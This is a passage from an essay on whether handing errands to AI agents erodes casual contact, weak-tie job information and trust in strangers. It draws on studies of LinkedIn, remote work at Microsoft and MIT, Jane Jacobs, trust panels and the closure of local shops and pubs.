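Yet Desai also goes out more. She used to put off doctor's appointments and haircuts, and hated phoning an airline for a refund. Now the agent prompts her and makes the arrangements. It also finds events for her to go to with her husband or friends, such as a Broadway play that she would once have seen on a poster and then missed. When an agent books a haircut that a person would never have got round to booking, it adds half an hour with a hairdresser and replaces no existing contact. Counting delegated tasks would wrongly class such cases as lost contact.

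She misses the time she used to call wasted, when she would browse chat groups and social media, message someone who seemed interesting, and end up meeting them for coffee. Many of her in-person friendships and professional contacts began that way. An agent that reads her messages and picks out what matters saves her the browsing, but some of those meetings may then never happen. She is one writer who works around technology, and she admits she may be unlike most people.

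Zhao's experiment also changed only its participants' habits, so, like any study of scattered volunteers, it may understate the effects when most people delegate to agents. By then, the sister who once knew the recipe might be asking an agent for it herself, and anyone who gave up their agents would have fewer people to turn to again.

Researchers could next repeat the experiment with people who already use agents for errands, asking half of them to do their own shopping, phoning and booking for a month or more. They would need to record whom each person spoke to, since Zhao's results do not distinguish talking to a cashier from talking to a sister. They would also need phone locations or receipts to check how often people went out, because participants would know what they had given up, and this could bias their own reports. Recruiting would be hard in 2026, when agents place about one online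 order in 6,000, but the study would show directly whether the errands people hand over had been bringing them into contact with anyone.

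## How acquaintances carry information, and what remote work showed

A chat can cheer someone up whatever it is about. It can also pass on useful information, as when a former colleague mentions that her new firm is hiring, or a neighbour mentions that the clinic is moving. Granovetter's argument for the value of weak ties is mainly about such information. It depends on who knows whom, and would hold even if nobody enjoyed the conversations.

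### Why outside news comes from acquaintances

Granovetter starts from the claim that the closer two people are, the more friends they have in common. One reason is the time they spend together. Suppose Priya spends 60% of her time with Tom and 40% with Lucy. If she sees them independently, all three will be together 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), so Tom and Lucy are bound to meet. They will probably get on, because close friends tend to be alike and both are close to Priya. They also have a reason to get on, since disliking each other would strain their friendships with her.

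People should therefore rarely have two close friends who don't know each other at all. Granovetter simplifies by assuming this never happens. He cites an analysis of 651 charts of who chose whom as a friend, and in 90% of them this pattern was rarer than chance would produce.

A bridge, in the strict sense, is a tie that provides the only route between two people. Suppose Priya and Tom are close friends, and Priya has another close friend, Lucy. Lucy then knows Tom, on the assumption that two close friends of the same person know each other. News can get from Priya to Tom through Lucy, so the tie between Priya and Tom is not a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other close friend. In practice, then, nearly all bridges are weak ties, though many weak ties are not bridges.

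Few ties in a large town are strict bridges, because the people they join are almost always connected by some other route too. Granovetter therefore adds the "local bridge", a tie between two people who would otherwise be more than two steps apart. If the next shortest route between them runs through a dozen other people, news probably won't get through that way, so their tie is effectively the only link.

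A person's close friends mostly know what she already knows, and she hears about the world beyond them from acquaintances. Granovetter's 1983 review calls the tie between two acquaintances a "crucial bridge between the two densely knit clumps of close friends".

### Ten people and 21 ties

In a hypothetical office, two teams of five work on different floors. Within each team everyone knows everyone, which makes 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 ties per team and 20 in all. One more tie connects the teams, because Dev from upstairs sometimes chats with Ella from downstairs in the lift. When Dev's team hears that the company is about to change its pension scheme, Dev mentions it to Ella, she tells her team, and all ten people know.

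| Tie removed | People the news can reach | Pairs of people with no route between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 of 45 |
| Dev and Ella | 5 | 25 of 45 |
| Any other | 10 | 0 of 45 |

Cutting the tie between Dev and Ella halves the number of people the news can reach. Cutting any of the other 20 ties doesn't change who hears it, though someone may hear it a step later. If Dev stops speaking to one of his teammates, the other three can still pass messages between the two.

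Cutting one of the 21 ties at random would reduce the reach of the news by only about a quarter of a person on average (5 ÷ 21), because nearly all the loss comes from the one tie between the teams. A researcher who looked only at that average might conclude that ties hardly matter. If a second pair of people also linked the teams, the news would still reach all ten people after either link was cut, and cutting both would halve its reach. People could therefore lose one acquaintance after another and still hear everything until the last link between two groups was lost.

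The arithmetic doesn't require the tie that joins the floors to be weak. But if Dev and Ella became close friends, his teammates would soon meet her, which would create other routes between the floors.

### Who tells people about jobs

Watts, in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, notes that Granovetter's 1973 paper is almost entirely qualitative, with no formulas and only a handful of statistics. The best-known of these come from the job-changers mentioned earlier, who were professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb. Of the 54 who had found their job through a personal contact, 16.7% saw that contact at least twice a week at the time, 55.6% less than twice a week but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less.

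When Granovetter asked people who had changed jobs whether a friend had told them about the new one, they often corrected him: "Not a friend, an acquaintance." Many of these contacts were old college friends, or former coworkers and employers, whom the job-changers had met again by chance or through a mutual friend.

Donald Light suggested a simpler explanation to Granovetter. Most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so most job news would come from acquaintances even if each were no more useful than a friend. Granovetter answered that nobody had good figures on how many acquaintances people have, and that close friends try harder to help, which should partly make up for their small number. The survey can't settle the question.

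His other evidence avoids Light's objection but has its own weaknesses. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's "small world" studies, volunteers tried to get a booklet to a stranger by passing it through people they knew. In one study with white senders and a Black target, 50% of the chains reached the target when the white person who first passed the booklet to a Black recipient called that recipient an acquaintance, compared with 26% for a "friend". In a Michigan school, 851 pupils listed their eight best friends in order. Researchers reached the fewest pupils by following the links from first and second choices, and the most by following seventh and eighth choices. However, even an eighth-best friend is usually closer than an acquaintance.

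### LinkedIn's experiments on 20 million people

Later studies of very large online networks seemed to contradict Granovetter, finding that people were more likely to end up at the same company as a close contact than as a distant one. But close friends often have similar skills and live near each other, so they may join the same employer without either passing on any news. To isolate the effect of the ties themselves, researchers needed to change people's ties at random and track their careers.

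LinkedIn, the professional networking site, had done this without setting out to test the theory. Between 2015 and 2019, it ran experiments that gave members different versions of "People You May Know", a feature that suggests new connections. Some versions led people to form more weak ties, and others more strong ones. A team from LinkedIn, MIT, Harvard and Stanford analysed the results in 2022. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who formed about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs.

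The team counted a job as having passed through a tie if one person worked at a company, the other joined it at least a year later, and the two had been connected for at least a year before that. It measured the strength of a tie by how many connections the two people shared and how often they messaged each other.

In the raw data, strong ties again seemed more useful. The result reversed when the analysis used only the differences that the experiments had created. When tie strength was measured by messages, the ties with the least contact led to the most job moves. When it was measured by shared connections, moderately weak ties helped most and the strongest ties helped least. The chance of a job move rose with the number of shared connections up to about ten, then fell.

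People given more weak ties also applied for more jobs, which suggests they heard about more openings. The effect was clearest in industries that rely heavily on software and could easily go remote. In less digital industries, strong ties had a larger effect than weak ones.

The LinkedIn study is much better evidence than a survey of 54 people, but the researchers could see only that someone had joined a contact's company, not whether the contact had told them about the job. The members who saw the suggestions were also slightly younger and more active in looking for work than other members, and LinkedIn has relatively few workers in retail and wholesale.

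Connections were most useful when they shared around ten connections with a person, and less useful when they shared none. A cashier who lives across town and knows none of the customer's friends would therefore seem unpromising by that measure, though promising by messages alone.

### Microsoft sends everyone home

In March 2020 Microsoft told its whole workforce to work from home. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2021) uses the employees who already did so to separate the effects of remote work from those of the pandemic. It covers the emails, calendars, instant messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 American employees over the first half of 2020.

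The method compares how two groups changed over the same months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of collaboration time spent with weak ties fell from 30% to 18% among people who had worked in the office, and from 30% to 27% among people who had always worked from home. The second group's working arrangements had not changed, so its three-point drop must be due to something else, such as school closures or stress. Subtracting that from the first group's twelve-point drop leaves nine points due to the move home. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and a parent used to working at home may have coped with closed schools differently from one who wasn't.

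*The Future of Information Work*, a later article by the Microsoft researchers, reports the main results, all as changes from the earlier level.

| Measure | Change caused by remote work |
|---|---|
| Share of collaboration time spent with weak ties | −32% |
| Number of bridging ties between working groups | −9% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with bridging ties | −41% |
| Number of other business groups a person was connected to | −7% |
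| Share of collaboration time spent with people in other business groups | −26% |

Most of the bridges survived, but people used them much less. They also added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones, so their networks became more fixed. Groups became more tightly connected internally. In the example of the two teams of five, the lift conversations became rarer and people talked more with others on their own floor.

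The data leave out talk in corridors and lifts, the contact that remote work removes most completely, so the true loss may be larger than the table suggests. But the researchers did not measure whether anyone missed useful news or whether teams did worse work. They infer that sharing new information "may" have become harder. Six months is also a short time for any loss of new ideas to show.

Yang and colleagues also separated the effects of a person's own move to remote work from those of their colleagues' moves, and found that for many of the effects, the colleagues' moves mattered as much. Someone who goes back to the office does not recover her old contacts if the people she used to run into are still at home.

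### Email between laboratories at MIT

In *The Effect of Co-location on Human Communication Networks*, Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) studied a longer closure, which began when MIT halted research on campus on 23 March 2020. They built a network for each day from the emails of 2,834 faculty members and other research staff, for 18 months starting shortly before the closure. Two people were linked if each emailed the other that day. A weak tie was a local bridge, meaning a link between two people who had no correspondent in common.

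Weak ties fell immediately. On an average weekday there were 6.2% fewer, a drop of about 56, and the number of new ones, between people who had not been linked before, fell by 38.7%. Researchers were keeping most of their old acquaintances but making far fewer new ones. The people they contacted also varied less from week to week. Several broader measures of the network hardly changed. About as many people were still connected to one another, and the number of links between departments did not fall significantly.

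Carmody and colleagues estimate a loss of 5,110 weak ties over the 16 months to July 2021, or about 1.8 per researcher. (The paper's abstract says "more than 4,800".) The figure seems to be a running total of weekly shortfalls, since it averages about 71 a week over the 72 weeks in their model, not far from the 56 that disappeared at the start. If so, two researchers who stopped emailing in April 2020 could add to the total every week until summer 2021. The loss was lasting, but the number of separate relationships that ended is probably well below 5,110.

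Comparing pairs of researchers by the distance between their offices gives better evidence that working apart caused the loss than the total does, because childcare and illness presumably affected researchers regardless of where their offices were. New weak ties fell significantly between people in different laboratories within 150 metres of each other, who would have met on the stairs or in the queue for coffee, but not between people whose offices were further apart and who seldom met by chance anyway.

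New weak ties within the same laboratory rose by about 1,765 over the period. Carmody and colleagues think people were emailing small questions that they used to ask in person, and it seems unlikely that lab-mates got to know each other better by staying at home. Because email records leave out speech, they can make a move from speech to writing look like a new relationship, and they could also miss some of the contact that people lost.

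### What returning to campus restored

MIT reopened in September 2021, and many laboratories had people in at most three days out of five. The number of weak ties then jumped by about 68 a day more than it had at the start of the previous autumn term. The share of new weak ties that formed between people in nearby laboratories was larger than expected, which fits the idea that chance meetings create them. But the total number of new weak ties was no higher than the researchers' model predicted from the year before, when almost everybody was at home.

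So the recovery was partial, at least in the first two months. Campus life had not fully returned either, because MIT still limited how many people could eat together and travel restrictions ruled out large events. In a computer simulation of the network, fully restoring physical proximity brought back all the weak ties. But the simulation assumes that proximity has the same effect before and after a long absence, so it can't show whether people who have lost the habit of chatting will resume it.

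Organisations can try to bring back casual contact. *The Future of Information Work* suggests virtual rooms that staff can drop into and time set aside for getting to know people in other teams, but its authors knew of no strong causal studies on whether such measures work. *Governing relational opportunity in hybrid work*, a review of research, describes one finding that formal efforts to encourage informal contact did not automatically restore spontaneous or useful exchanges. It also reports that remote and hybrid staff may know who has the knowledge they need but lack the confidence to approach that person. A few earlier chats would presumably make that easier.

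### Whole days without seeing anyone

Remote work also affected how much time people spent alone. In *Home Alone*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) compared Americans in jobs that can be done from home, such as software engineering and marketing, with those in jobs that mostly have to be done in person, such as nursing. They used five national surveys of 588,322 working adults from 2011 to 2024, leaving out 2020 and 2021. According to CIDRAP's *Another pandemic repercussion*, people in jobs that can be done from home came to spend about one more waking hour alone each day, relative to people in in-person jobs.

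The share of days they spent entirely alone rose by 1.9 percentage points, an increase of half. The share on which they had no human contact at all, even with a barista or a passer-by, rose by one point, or about four more days a year. That share rose by 3.9 points, or about 14 days a year, for people who lived alone, but by only 0.3 points for people who lived with others.

This research covers people's lives outside work, which the Microsoft and MIT studies could not. The researchers found that remote workers "did not substantially compensate by socializing more outside of work hours", CBS News reports, although under time reallocation they would spend some of their saved commuting time with friends. CIDRAP reports that people in jobs suited to remote work spent less time with friends than other workers did. Harrington suggests that friends who finish work at different times and in different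 places find it harder to meet. An office brings people to the same part of town at five o'clock, which makes it easy to arrange a drink afterwards.

Psychological distress also rose 0.1 standard deviations more among people whose jobs could go remote. The rise was about twice as large for those who lived alone as for those who lived with others. The average difference is small, about the same size as the change in loneliness when people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, though loneliness and distress are different feelings.

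The analysis compares occupations and doesn't follow individuals who began working from home. Many software engineers still go to the office, so the average would understate the effect on those who don't. Desk jobs also changed in other ways after 2021, including with the arrival of ChatGPT, and the effects of those changes would be mixed in with those of remote work. According to Psychiatric News' *As Remote Work Rises Mental Health Declines*, the analysis couldn't distinguish fully remote work from hybrid work, and people may adapt in time.

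People still like remote work. Emanuel says in GBH's *People love working from home but does it love them back* (2026) that, according to other studies, workers would give up 4 to 10% of their earnings to work remotely. Epley, whose study found that Chicago commuters misjudged how much they would enjoy company, says in the same piece that "people might be choosing poorly". Harrington thinks people notice the commute they skip more than the company they slowly lose. If she is right, the popularity of AI agents will be poor evidence that people can do without the contacts the agents remove.

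### Asking AI before a colleague

Remote workers still had to ask each other things, if only by email. AI can remove the need to ask, though few participants in Zhao's experiment explicitly mentioned going back to people for such help.

For *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), Chow, Deng and colleagues asked 248 American office workers to imagine ten situations in which they had to prepare something for a presentation later that day. In some situations they had done the task with an AI tool, and in others without one. After each, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback.

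Their scores were 0.24 points lower on average when they had used AI. The drop varied with the task, as the table shows.

| Task | Change in willingness to consult the colleague when AI had helped | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Coming up with ideas | −0.41 | Yes |
| Getting feedback on a draft | −0.26 | Yes |
| Getting reassurance about one's own view | −0.17 | No |
| Looking up information | −0.12 | No |

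Looking things up changed least, even though AI is good at it, because participants already had little wish to bother a colleague with a factual question. The largest drop was in asking for ideas, where, according to Granovetter's theory, an acquaintance from another team should be most valuable. One participant thought AI would come up with better ideas than co-workers would.

It made no significant difference whether the AI had assisted with the task or done all of it. If that holds outside the experiment, an assistant could reduce conversation between colleagues as much as an agent does. An AI tool with access to the company's files did not reduce people's overall willingness to ask any more than a general one.

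Whether colleagues could see the exchange with the AI did matter. People who had used it privately scored 0.31 points lower than those who had used it in a shared workspace. Half the AI scenarios were private and half were shared, so private use must have lowered the score by roughly 0.4 compared with no AI, and shared use by about 0.1. Participants explained that a colleague who had seen the exchange would not need the whole story and would know that they had already tried.

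Chow and colleagues asked people what they would do about an imaginary presentation with an imaginary colleague. They did not count actual messages, so a half-point change on their five-point scale could mean many fewer conversations or only slightly fewer. They also recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, and these people are probably the most willing to rely on it.

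Other research they describe found similar effects in other settings. Service workers in China who collaborated more with AI asked colleagues for less help, and students with access to generative AI asked less of their classmates and teachers. People also feel less indebted when a machine helps them. However, one set of studies found that employees who often used AI at work were lonelier, but that their wish for company also led them to offer colleagues more help. For some people, offering more help may therefore make up for asking fewer questions.

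### News that nobody asked for

An AI system may well answer a question better than an acquaintance would. It draws on far more than any one person has read, and it gives Dev's and Ella's teams the same access to anything published. If the pension change is on the company's website, either team can learn of it without the tie between Dev and Ella, provided that someone thinks to ask.

Ella learned that the pension scheme was changing because Dev happened to mention it. She had no reason to suspect a change, so she would not have thought to ask. Similarly, some of Granovetter's job-changers heard about their new job from people they had almost forgotten. He found it remarkable that such people could supply crucial information.

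Agents can also offer news unprompted, as Desai's does when it tells her about plays she might like. But it chooses from what is online or in the accounts she has opened to it, based on what it has learned about her tastes. In this it resembles a close friend, who knows what she likes and moves in similar circles. An acquaintance may mention something that nobody would have picked out for her. A designer could make an agent's choices more random, but the agent still couldn't report a vacancy that the manager hasn't advertised or a rumour that nobody has written down.

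Some news is also more useful when it comes from a person. Granovetter traced most of the job information he studied to its source. In 39.1% of cases it had come straight from the employer, whom the job-changer already knew, and in another 45.3% it had passed through one person in between. Someone that close to the employer can put in a word for the applicant. The few people who had heard through longer chains were more like those who had answered advertisements. They tended to be young and at risk of unemployment, and probably nobody had spoken up for them. An agent that scans every job site can help someone find and answer advertisements, but that does not give them a contact who can recommend them to the employer.

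Software can also lead people to the right acquaintances. LinkedIn's connection suggestions created weak ties that changed where people worked, though some versions the company tested produced more strong ties. Whether agents narrow or widen a person's circle depends partly on whether they are built to answer questions themselves or to refer the person to, say, a colleague in accounts who dealt with the same problem last year.

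### From the office to the shop counter

Remote work is the best available test of what happens when people lose incidental contact, but it is an imperfect guide to losing contact with pharmacists and newsagents. Colleagues have a lot of news that is useful to each other, because they share an employer and often a profession, and they can follow up a chat in the lift with an email. A customer usually can't do that with a cashier, who is mostly an absent tie in Granovetter's sense. The methods used at Microsoft and MIT would record no tie between a customer and a cashier.

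The scale also differs, because remote work removed most of a day's company at once, while an agent that takes over four errands a week removes a few minutes of it. The losses in *Home Alone* came from missing colleagues, baristas and passers-by together, so we can't tell how many of the extra solitary days a person would have avoided by buying a loaf from a shop assistant. For people who live alone and work from home, that exchange may now be the only conversation of the day, and handing the errand to an agent could leave them with none.

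Microsoft employees lost contact with colleagues both because they worked from home themselves and because their colleagues did. This suggests that if delegation to AI agents spreads, even people who still run their own errands may lose contact with acquaintances. A customer who still walks to the pharmacy, for example, may no longer meet the man from her street there because he has stopped going.

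A shop could matter more than an office in one respect, because it can link many groups that are otherwise unconnected. A newsagent may serve people from ten streets who have nothing to do with each other. If he passes on what he hears, he connects 45 pairs of streets. When one customer starts sending an agent, her street may lose its link to the other nine. When the newsagent closes his counter, all 45 connections go at once, including those between customers who never used an agent. This depends on the newsagent passing on what he hears, and some don't.

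## Casual contact, trust in strangers and civic life

A local newsagent's customers may come to trust him, and through him they may form an idea of what the people nearby are like. Jane Jacobs (1961), in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities*, argued that this kind of trust keeps a street safe and lets a neighbourhood act together when something goes wrong. If she was right, people who hand their errands to AI agents give up a chance to build that trust, as well as pleasant chats and tips about jobs, and their neighbours may be worse off too. Other researchers doubt that adults learn to trust strangers from everyday dealings at all.

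### Trust built up on errands

Jacobs, an American writer on cities, thought that people on a street come to trust one another through many small public contacts. They get advice from the grocer, nod to two boys on a stoop, hear about a job from the hardware man and borrow a dollar from the druggist. Each exchange is trivial, but Jacobs wrote that "the sum is not trivial at all". She emphasized that most of these contacts happen by chance while people are out on errands. Each person also controls how far a contact goes, so nobody takes on a private commitment.

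Jacobs's fullest example is Bernie Jaffe's candy store, around the corner from her home in New York. On one winter morning he saw children across the road on their way to school, lent one customer an umbrella and another a dollar, took in parcels for people who were out, told someone looking for a flat about local rents and listened to somebody's troubles at home. At a nearby delicatessen, Joe Cornacchia kept a drawer with about a dozen keys that residents had left for their visitors. They chose him because he was responsible and didn't think it was his business whom they let into their homes. Jaffe also respected his customers' privacy. When Jacobs asked whether he ever introduced them to each other, he looked dismayed. If he knew two people in the shop shared an interest, he would bring up the subject and let them continue the conversation themselves.

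An AI agent could look up the rents and perhaps arrange for a neighbour's parcel to come another day. But Jaffe did these things because he was there anyway, whereas an agent would do them only for its user and would not help anyone's children cross the road.

To show what a street is like without such shops, Jacobs compared two sides of a wide street in East Harlem, where residents had roughly the same incomes and were of the same races. On the old side, which was full of shops and people standing about, adults kept the children under control. On the other side, a housing project, children with an open fire hydrant drenched passers-by and sprayed water through the windows of homes and cars, and nobody dared to stop them. Jacobs thought this was because the adults did not know whose children these were or who would back them up if they stepped in. Her comparison covers only one street, she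 was arguing a case, and the families in the project may also have known each other for less time.

The trust she describes is narrower than generalised trust. It is only a resident's confidence that people on their own street will support them, and someone with plenty of it could still expect strangers across town to cheat them.

The political scientist Robert Putnam made the larger claim that networks and trust help a whole society to cooperate. His book *Bowling Alone* (2000) traced the decline of American clubs and other shared activities. *Drinking Alone* (Bolet, 2021), a study of British pub closures, summarises this tradition. According to that summary, people who have active friendships and belong to groups such as bowling leagues or parent-teacher associations are more likely to trust others, and they learn to cooperate. The proposed mechanism is practice. Members of a bowling league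 find that the others turn up and pay their share, get used to doing the same, and come to expect it of people outside the league.

A checkout queue offers much less practice. The customer and the cashier have no shared project, and the exchange ends before either has much chance to let the other down. Putnam's argument therefore applies only weakly to cashiers unless Jacobs is also right that trivial contacts add up.

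### Can adults learn to trust strangers?

Eric Uslaner, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks that clubs and shops have little to do with trust in strangers. In slides published by the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs, he separates three kinds of trust. People gain strategic trust from daily experience, as when a customer learns that a particular mechanic is honest. Particularised trust is trust in people like oneself. Generalised trust extends to strangers, especially those who are different, and Uslaner argues that people learn it early in life from their parents and mostly keep it. In his view, friendships, divorce, being the victim of a crime and taking part in civic life don't change it much.

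On this account, a customer's trust in a friendly pharmacist does not extend to strangers. Part of Uslaner's evidence is that Americans' trust varies with where their ancestors came from. The political science website Good Authority reports that Americans of Nordic, British and German ancestry are more trusting than others after controlling for other factors, and that the effect of Nordic ancestry is about twice that of British ancestry. If families pass trust down for generations, joining more clubs is unlikely to raise it, and Uslaner himself doubted that it would.

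Surveys find that people who belong to clubs are more trusting, but a suspicious person may never join a club, so the surveys cannot show which came first. In *Social Connectedness and Generalized Trust*, Sturgis, Patulny and colleagues (2012) tried to get around this with a British survey that interviewed the same people year after year. Between 1998 and 2008 it asked them six times whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful". The researchers compared each of the 8,883 people with themselves in other years, much as the clicker study did across days. If a woman joined a choir in 2002, the method checks whether she became more likely to give the trusting answer afterwards.

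They found little support for the idea that trust comes from clubs, friends or neighbours. This is a serious problem for Putnam's theory, and it makes much slighter contacts less likely to have a large effect on trust.

Their data don't fit Uslaner's view very well either. Nearly half of the people changed their answer at least once. Some of those changes are noise, since an unsure person may answer differently on different days. But noise should mostly cancel out across thousands of people, and the share who trusted others fell from 44% in 2003 to 33% in 2008. Sturgis and colleagues suspect that events affecting the whole country caused the fall, though they can't say which. A country's level of trust can also rise, as Denmark's did markedly between 1979 and 2009.

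Other panel studies, which follow the same people over time, have looked for what does change an individual's trust. In *Re-evaluating the individual level causes of trust*, only two changes predicted a later rise in trust: gaining a qualification after compulsory schooling and coming to feel better about the household's finances. Dawson (2019), in *How persistent is generalised trust?*, found that British people's trust changes but tends to return to its long-term level, and concludes that efforts to raise trust should concentrate on childhood.

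If so, adults who start using AI agents might become a little less trusting for a while and then recover. But people may use agents for the rest of their lives, and the fact that trust recovers after a temporary disturbance doesn't show that it would recover while the cause continued. The panel studies also looked at clubs, friends and life events, not at encounters in shops. Comparing a person with herself over time can reveal only the effects of things that changed, so data on someone who bought bread from the same baker throughout the decade can't show how the baker affected her trust.

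The closest evidence on everyday dealings with strangers comes from *Do Strong Family Ties Inhibit Trust?*, which combined a British panel survey with a trust game. In the usual version of this game, one player decides whether to hand money to an unknown partner, who gains from it and can then return some or keep it all. The study therefore measured behaviour as well as survey answers. People with strong family ties trusted strangers less, and the paper argues that the ties were the cause. It attributes the effect to "outward exposure", meaning how much people have to deal with strangers and learn from it. Factors that promoted exposure were associated with more trust, and factors that limited it with less.

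This is the best support for Jacobs among the trust studies, because it suggests that adults learn from strangers. In the American time diaries, extra hours at home went with more time with family and less with friends. If people spend the time that agents save them in the same way, they could end up with closer families and less trust in everyone else. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to meet strangers, and "exposure" covers far more than buying stamps. Someone who travels for work to meet new clients presumably learns much more about strangers than someone who makes a year of trips to the post office.

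### Markets and fairness

People who trade with strangers also seem to treat them more fairly. In a study published in 2010, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had members of 15 populations, from foragers in Tanzania to townspeople in Missouri, play games for real money. In the simplest game, one player received about a day's wage and chose how much to give to an anonymous member of the same community. The team reported that players shared more equally in places where households bought more of their food instead of hunting, gathering or growing it. Players who belonged to a world religion such as Christianity or Islam also made larger offers in some of the games.

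One explanation is that communities can trade widely only if they have norms for dealing with people who are neither relatives nor friends. Markets usually involve casual contact, but the team measured market exchange by the share of its calories that a household bought, so the results can't show whether that contact matters. A household that buys all its food from a grocer it chats with would get the same score as one whose agent orders everything online.

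In most of the places Henrich's team studied, buying food presumably meant meeting the seller, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of trade from the effect of meeting in person. If fairness comes from living in a society with rules for trade, AI agents should do no harm, and may even help by letting people buy from more sellers. If people have to practise fair dealing in person, agents would take away that practice. Even then, fairness might decline slowly, because the norms could be generations old and laws on refunds and false advertising would still enforce some of them.

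### Trusting the platform instead of the seller

A customer who buys meat from the same butcher for years learns whether he is honest. On a large shopping website she may never notice who the seller is, because she relies on other buyers' reviews and the site's promise to refund her. If an agent shops for her, she may not even choose the seller, and if the steak is bad, she will probably blame the site or the agent.

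In Uslaner's terms, her strategic trust has moved from a person to a company, and her generalised trust should stay the same. This can be a good trade, because it lets people buy from sellers abroad whom they would never trust with their money directly.

A shopper learns less about people when she buys through a website than when she deals with the seller in person. If a butcher she barely knows tells her to skip the expensive cut because the cheaper one is fresher, she has some evidence that a near-stranger can be decent. An online seller who sends the right parcel had good reason to do so whatever his character, because he risked a refund and a bad review. Whether it goes well or badly, an online purchase gives her little evidence about how far most people can be trusted. But a dishonest shop may also do less damage to a customer's faith in people if she buys from it through a website.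 The effect of removing contact with sellers therefore depends on whether they had been making a good impression.

She also needs some reason to trust the agent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, want the law to let people use agents wherever they could act themselves. In return, an agent would have to identify itself and the person it acts for. Where that person could have stayed anonymous, it would only have to prove that somebody had authorised it. It would also owe the person the loyalty, care and obedience that the law already requires of human agents, so it could not collect training data for its maker while doing the shopping. Pattison and colleagues worry that shopping platforms will shut out independent agents and steer people towards agents that serve the platform. They accept that when two agents negotiate, the person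 with the weaker one may get a worse deal.

These proposals describe how to make agents deserve trust, but they contain no data on whether people who use agents trust each other less. They do show how much formal procedure is needed to replace a customer's familiarity with a butcher. Jacobs thought some kinds of trust could not survive being formalized. She wrote that nobody in their right mind would use a service for holding house keys if it asked for identification and sold insurance against mishaps. People now seem more willing to trust formal services than she expected. Desai gave the agent that handled her inbox and finances access to more of her private life than a key in Cornacchia's drawer would have.

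### When enough customers delegate, the counter closes

People who never delegate errands to an AI agent can lose casual contact too, because a shop can afford to staff a counter only if enough customers use it. In an invented example, a counter serves 200 customers a day, earns $1.50 from each after the cost of goods, and pays its one worker $120 a day. It needs 80 customers a day to cover that wage ($120 ÷ $1.50), so it closes once more than 60% of its customers delegate.

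| Customers who delegate | Customers left | Earned in a day | Left after the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | $300.00 | $180.00 |
| 60 (30%) | 140 | $210.00 | $90.00 |
| 120 (60%) | 80 | $120.00 | $0 |
| 121 (60.5%) | 79 | $118.50 | −$1.50 |

Each of the first 120 people to delegate gives up her own exchange at the counter. When one more person delegates, the counter closes, and 79 people who never used an agent lose theirs too. The earlier formula leaves out these 79 because *n* counts only the contacts that an agent removes from its own user's week. Any one of the 121 could have kept the counter open by going back, but none of them had a reason to think about the 79. If 130 people had delegated, ten would have had to go back to keep it open.

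More generally, if *N* is the number of daily customers, *m* the amount earned on each and *w* the daily wage, the counter closes when the share who delegate exceeds 1 − *w* ÷ (*N* × *m*). A village shop with 90 customers and the same costs could lose only ten. If the shop with 200 customers also had to pay $60 a day in rent, it would need 120 customers and close once more than 40% delegated. Places with few customers, or high rents relative to their trade, would lose their counters first. The last customers would probably include many of those who value a counter most, such as the older and disabled people who told Opinium that they prefer human service.

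Unlike the owner in this example, a real shop owner could shorten the opening hours, raise prices or install a self-checkout. A customer's agent might also order from the same shop, which would still earn its $1.50. The owner might then find it cheaper to lock the door and pack orders in the back, so the shop could survive without serving anyone in person. The 79 customers may also switch to another shop nearby, and their spending could keep its counter open. This would replace some of the contact they lost, unless they have no car and the next shop is five miles away.

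AI agents still place far too few orders to close shops by themselves. But ordinary online shopping has already taken sales from many shops, and one that is barely staying open can close after losing a few more customers.

### What happened when local places closed

Jacobs thought that losing such places also weakens organised civic life. She retold an interview with the principal of a New York primary school near a new housing project, who recalled that the Parents Association had been very strong before the project and had only a few active members afterwards. The project had meeting rooms, game rooms and benches, but no bars, candy stores or restaurants. Jacobs concluded that formal organisations need an informal public life underneath them, in which people already know each other by sight. The principal may have been right to blame the lack of such places, but the new buildings had also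 uprooted the community, and people lose touch when they move even if they still have informal places to meet.

Larger studies have looked at what happens to civic life and politics when local shops and pubs close. *Wal-Mart and Social Capital* (Goetz and Rupasingha, 2006) covers 2,978 American counties in the 1990s, when Walmart was driving many small shops out of business. Its index of social capital combines the number of associations per resident, the number of non-profit organisations, turnout in the 2000 presidential election and the share of households that returned their census form.

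Goetz and Rupasingha say that Walmart avoids counties with strong social capital, where residents resist it, so they replaced the actual number of new stores with the number predicted from other features of each county. Each additional store was associated with a fall of 0.198 in their social capital index, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Turnout was about 0.6 percentage points lower, against an average of 53.7%. The researchers say that the effect on the index is not large, but the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local business, headlined its summary *Wal-Mart Destroys Social Capital, Study Finds*.

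The results for individual measures are mixed. Counties that had more Walmarts in 1987 had higher census response rates in 2000 and more church members, while counties that gained stores during the decade had fewer church members. The index also counts bowling alleys, golf courses and fitness centres as associations, some of which are businesses that may close for the same reasons as other small businesses.

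Three economists, Carden, Courtemanche and Meiners, then looked for the same effect and mostly did not find it. They used individual surveys and county data, and counted the years each area had been exposed to Walmart. Their measures included team sports, card games, club meetings, worship, dinner parties, voting and volunteering, according to the Independent Institute, a think tank. Most of the estimated effects were too close to zero to be statistically significant. The economists had expected as much, since they called the effect "theoretically ambiguous", Good Authority reports. A family that does all its shopping in one cheap trip, for instance, might have more time and money for a dinner party.

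British pubs are a better example of places where people go to meet each other. More than a quarter have closed since 2001. Bolet used commercial records of pubs in England and Wales and a household survey from 2013 to 2016 to study support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), a radical right party that campaigned to leave the European Union. She focused on "community pubs", which she identified as pubs in poorer areas, away from the high street, that were independent or belonged to the cheap Wetherspoon chain.

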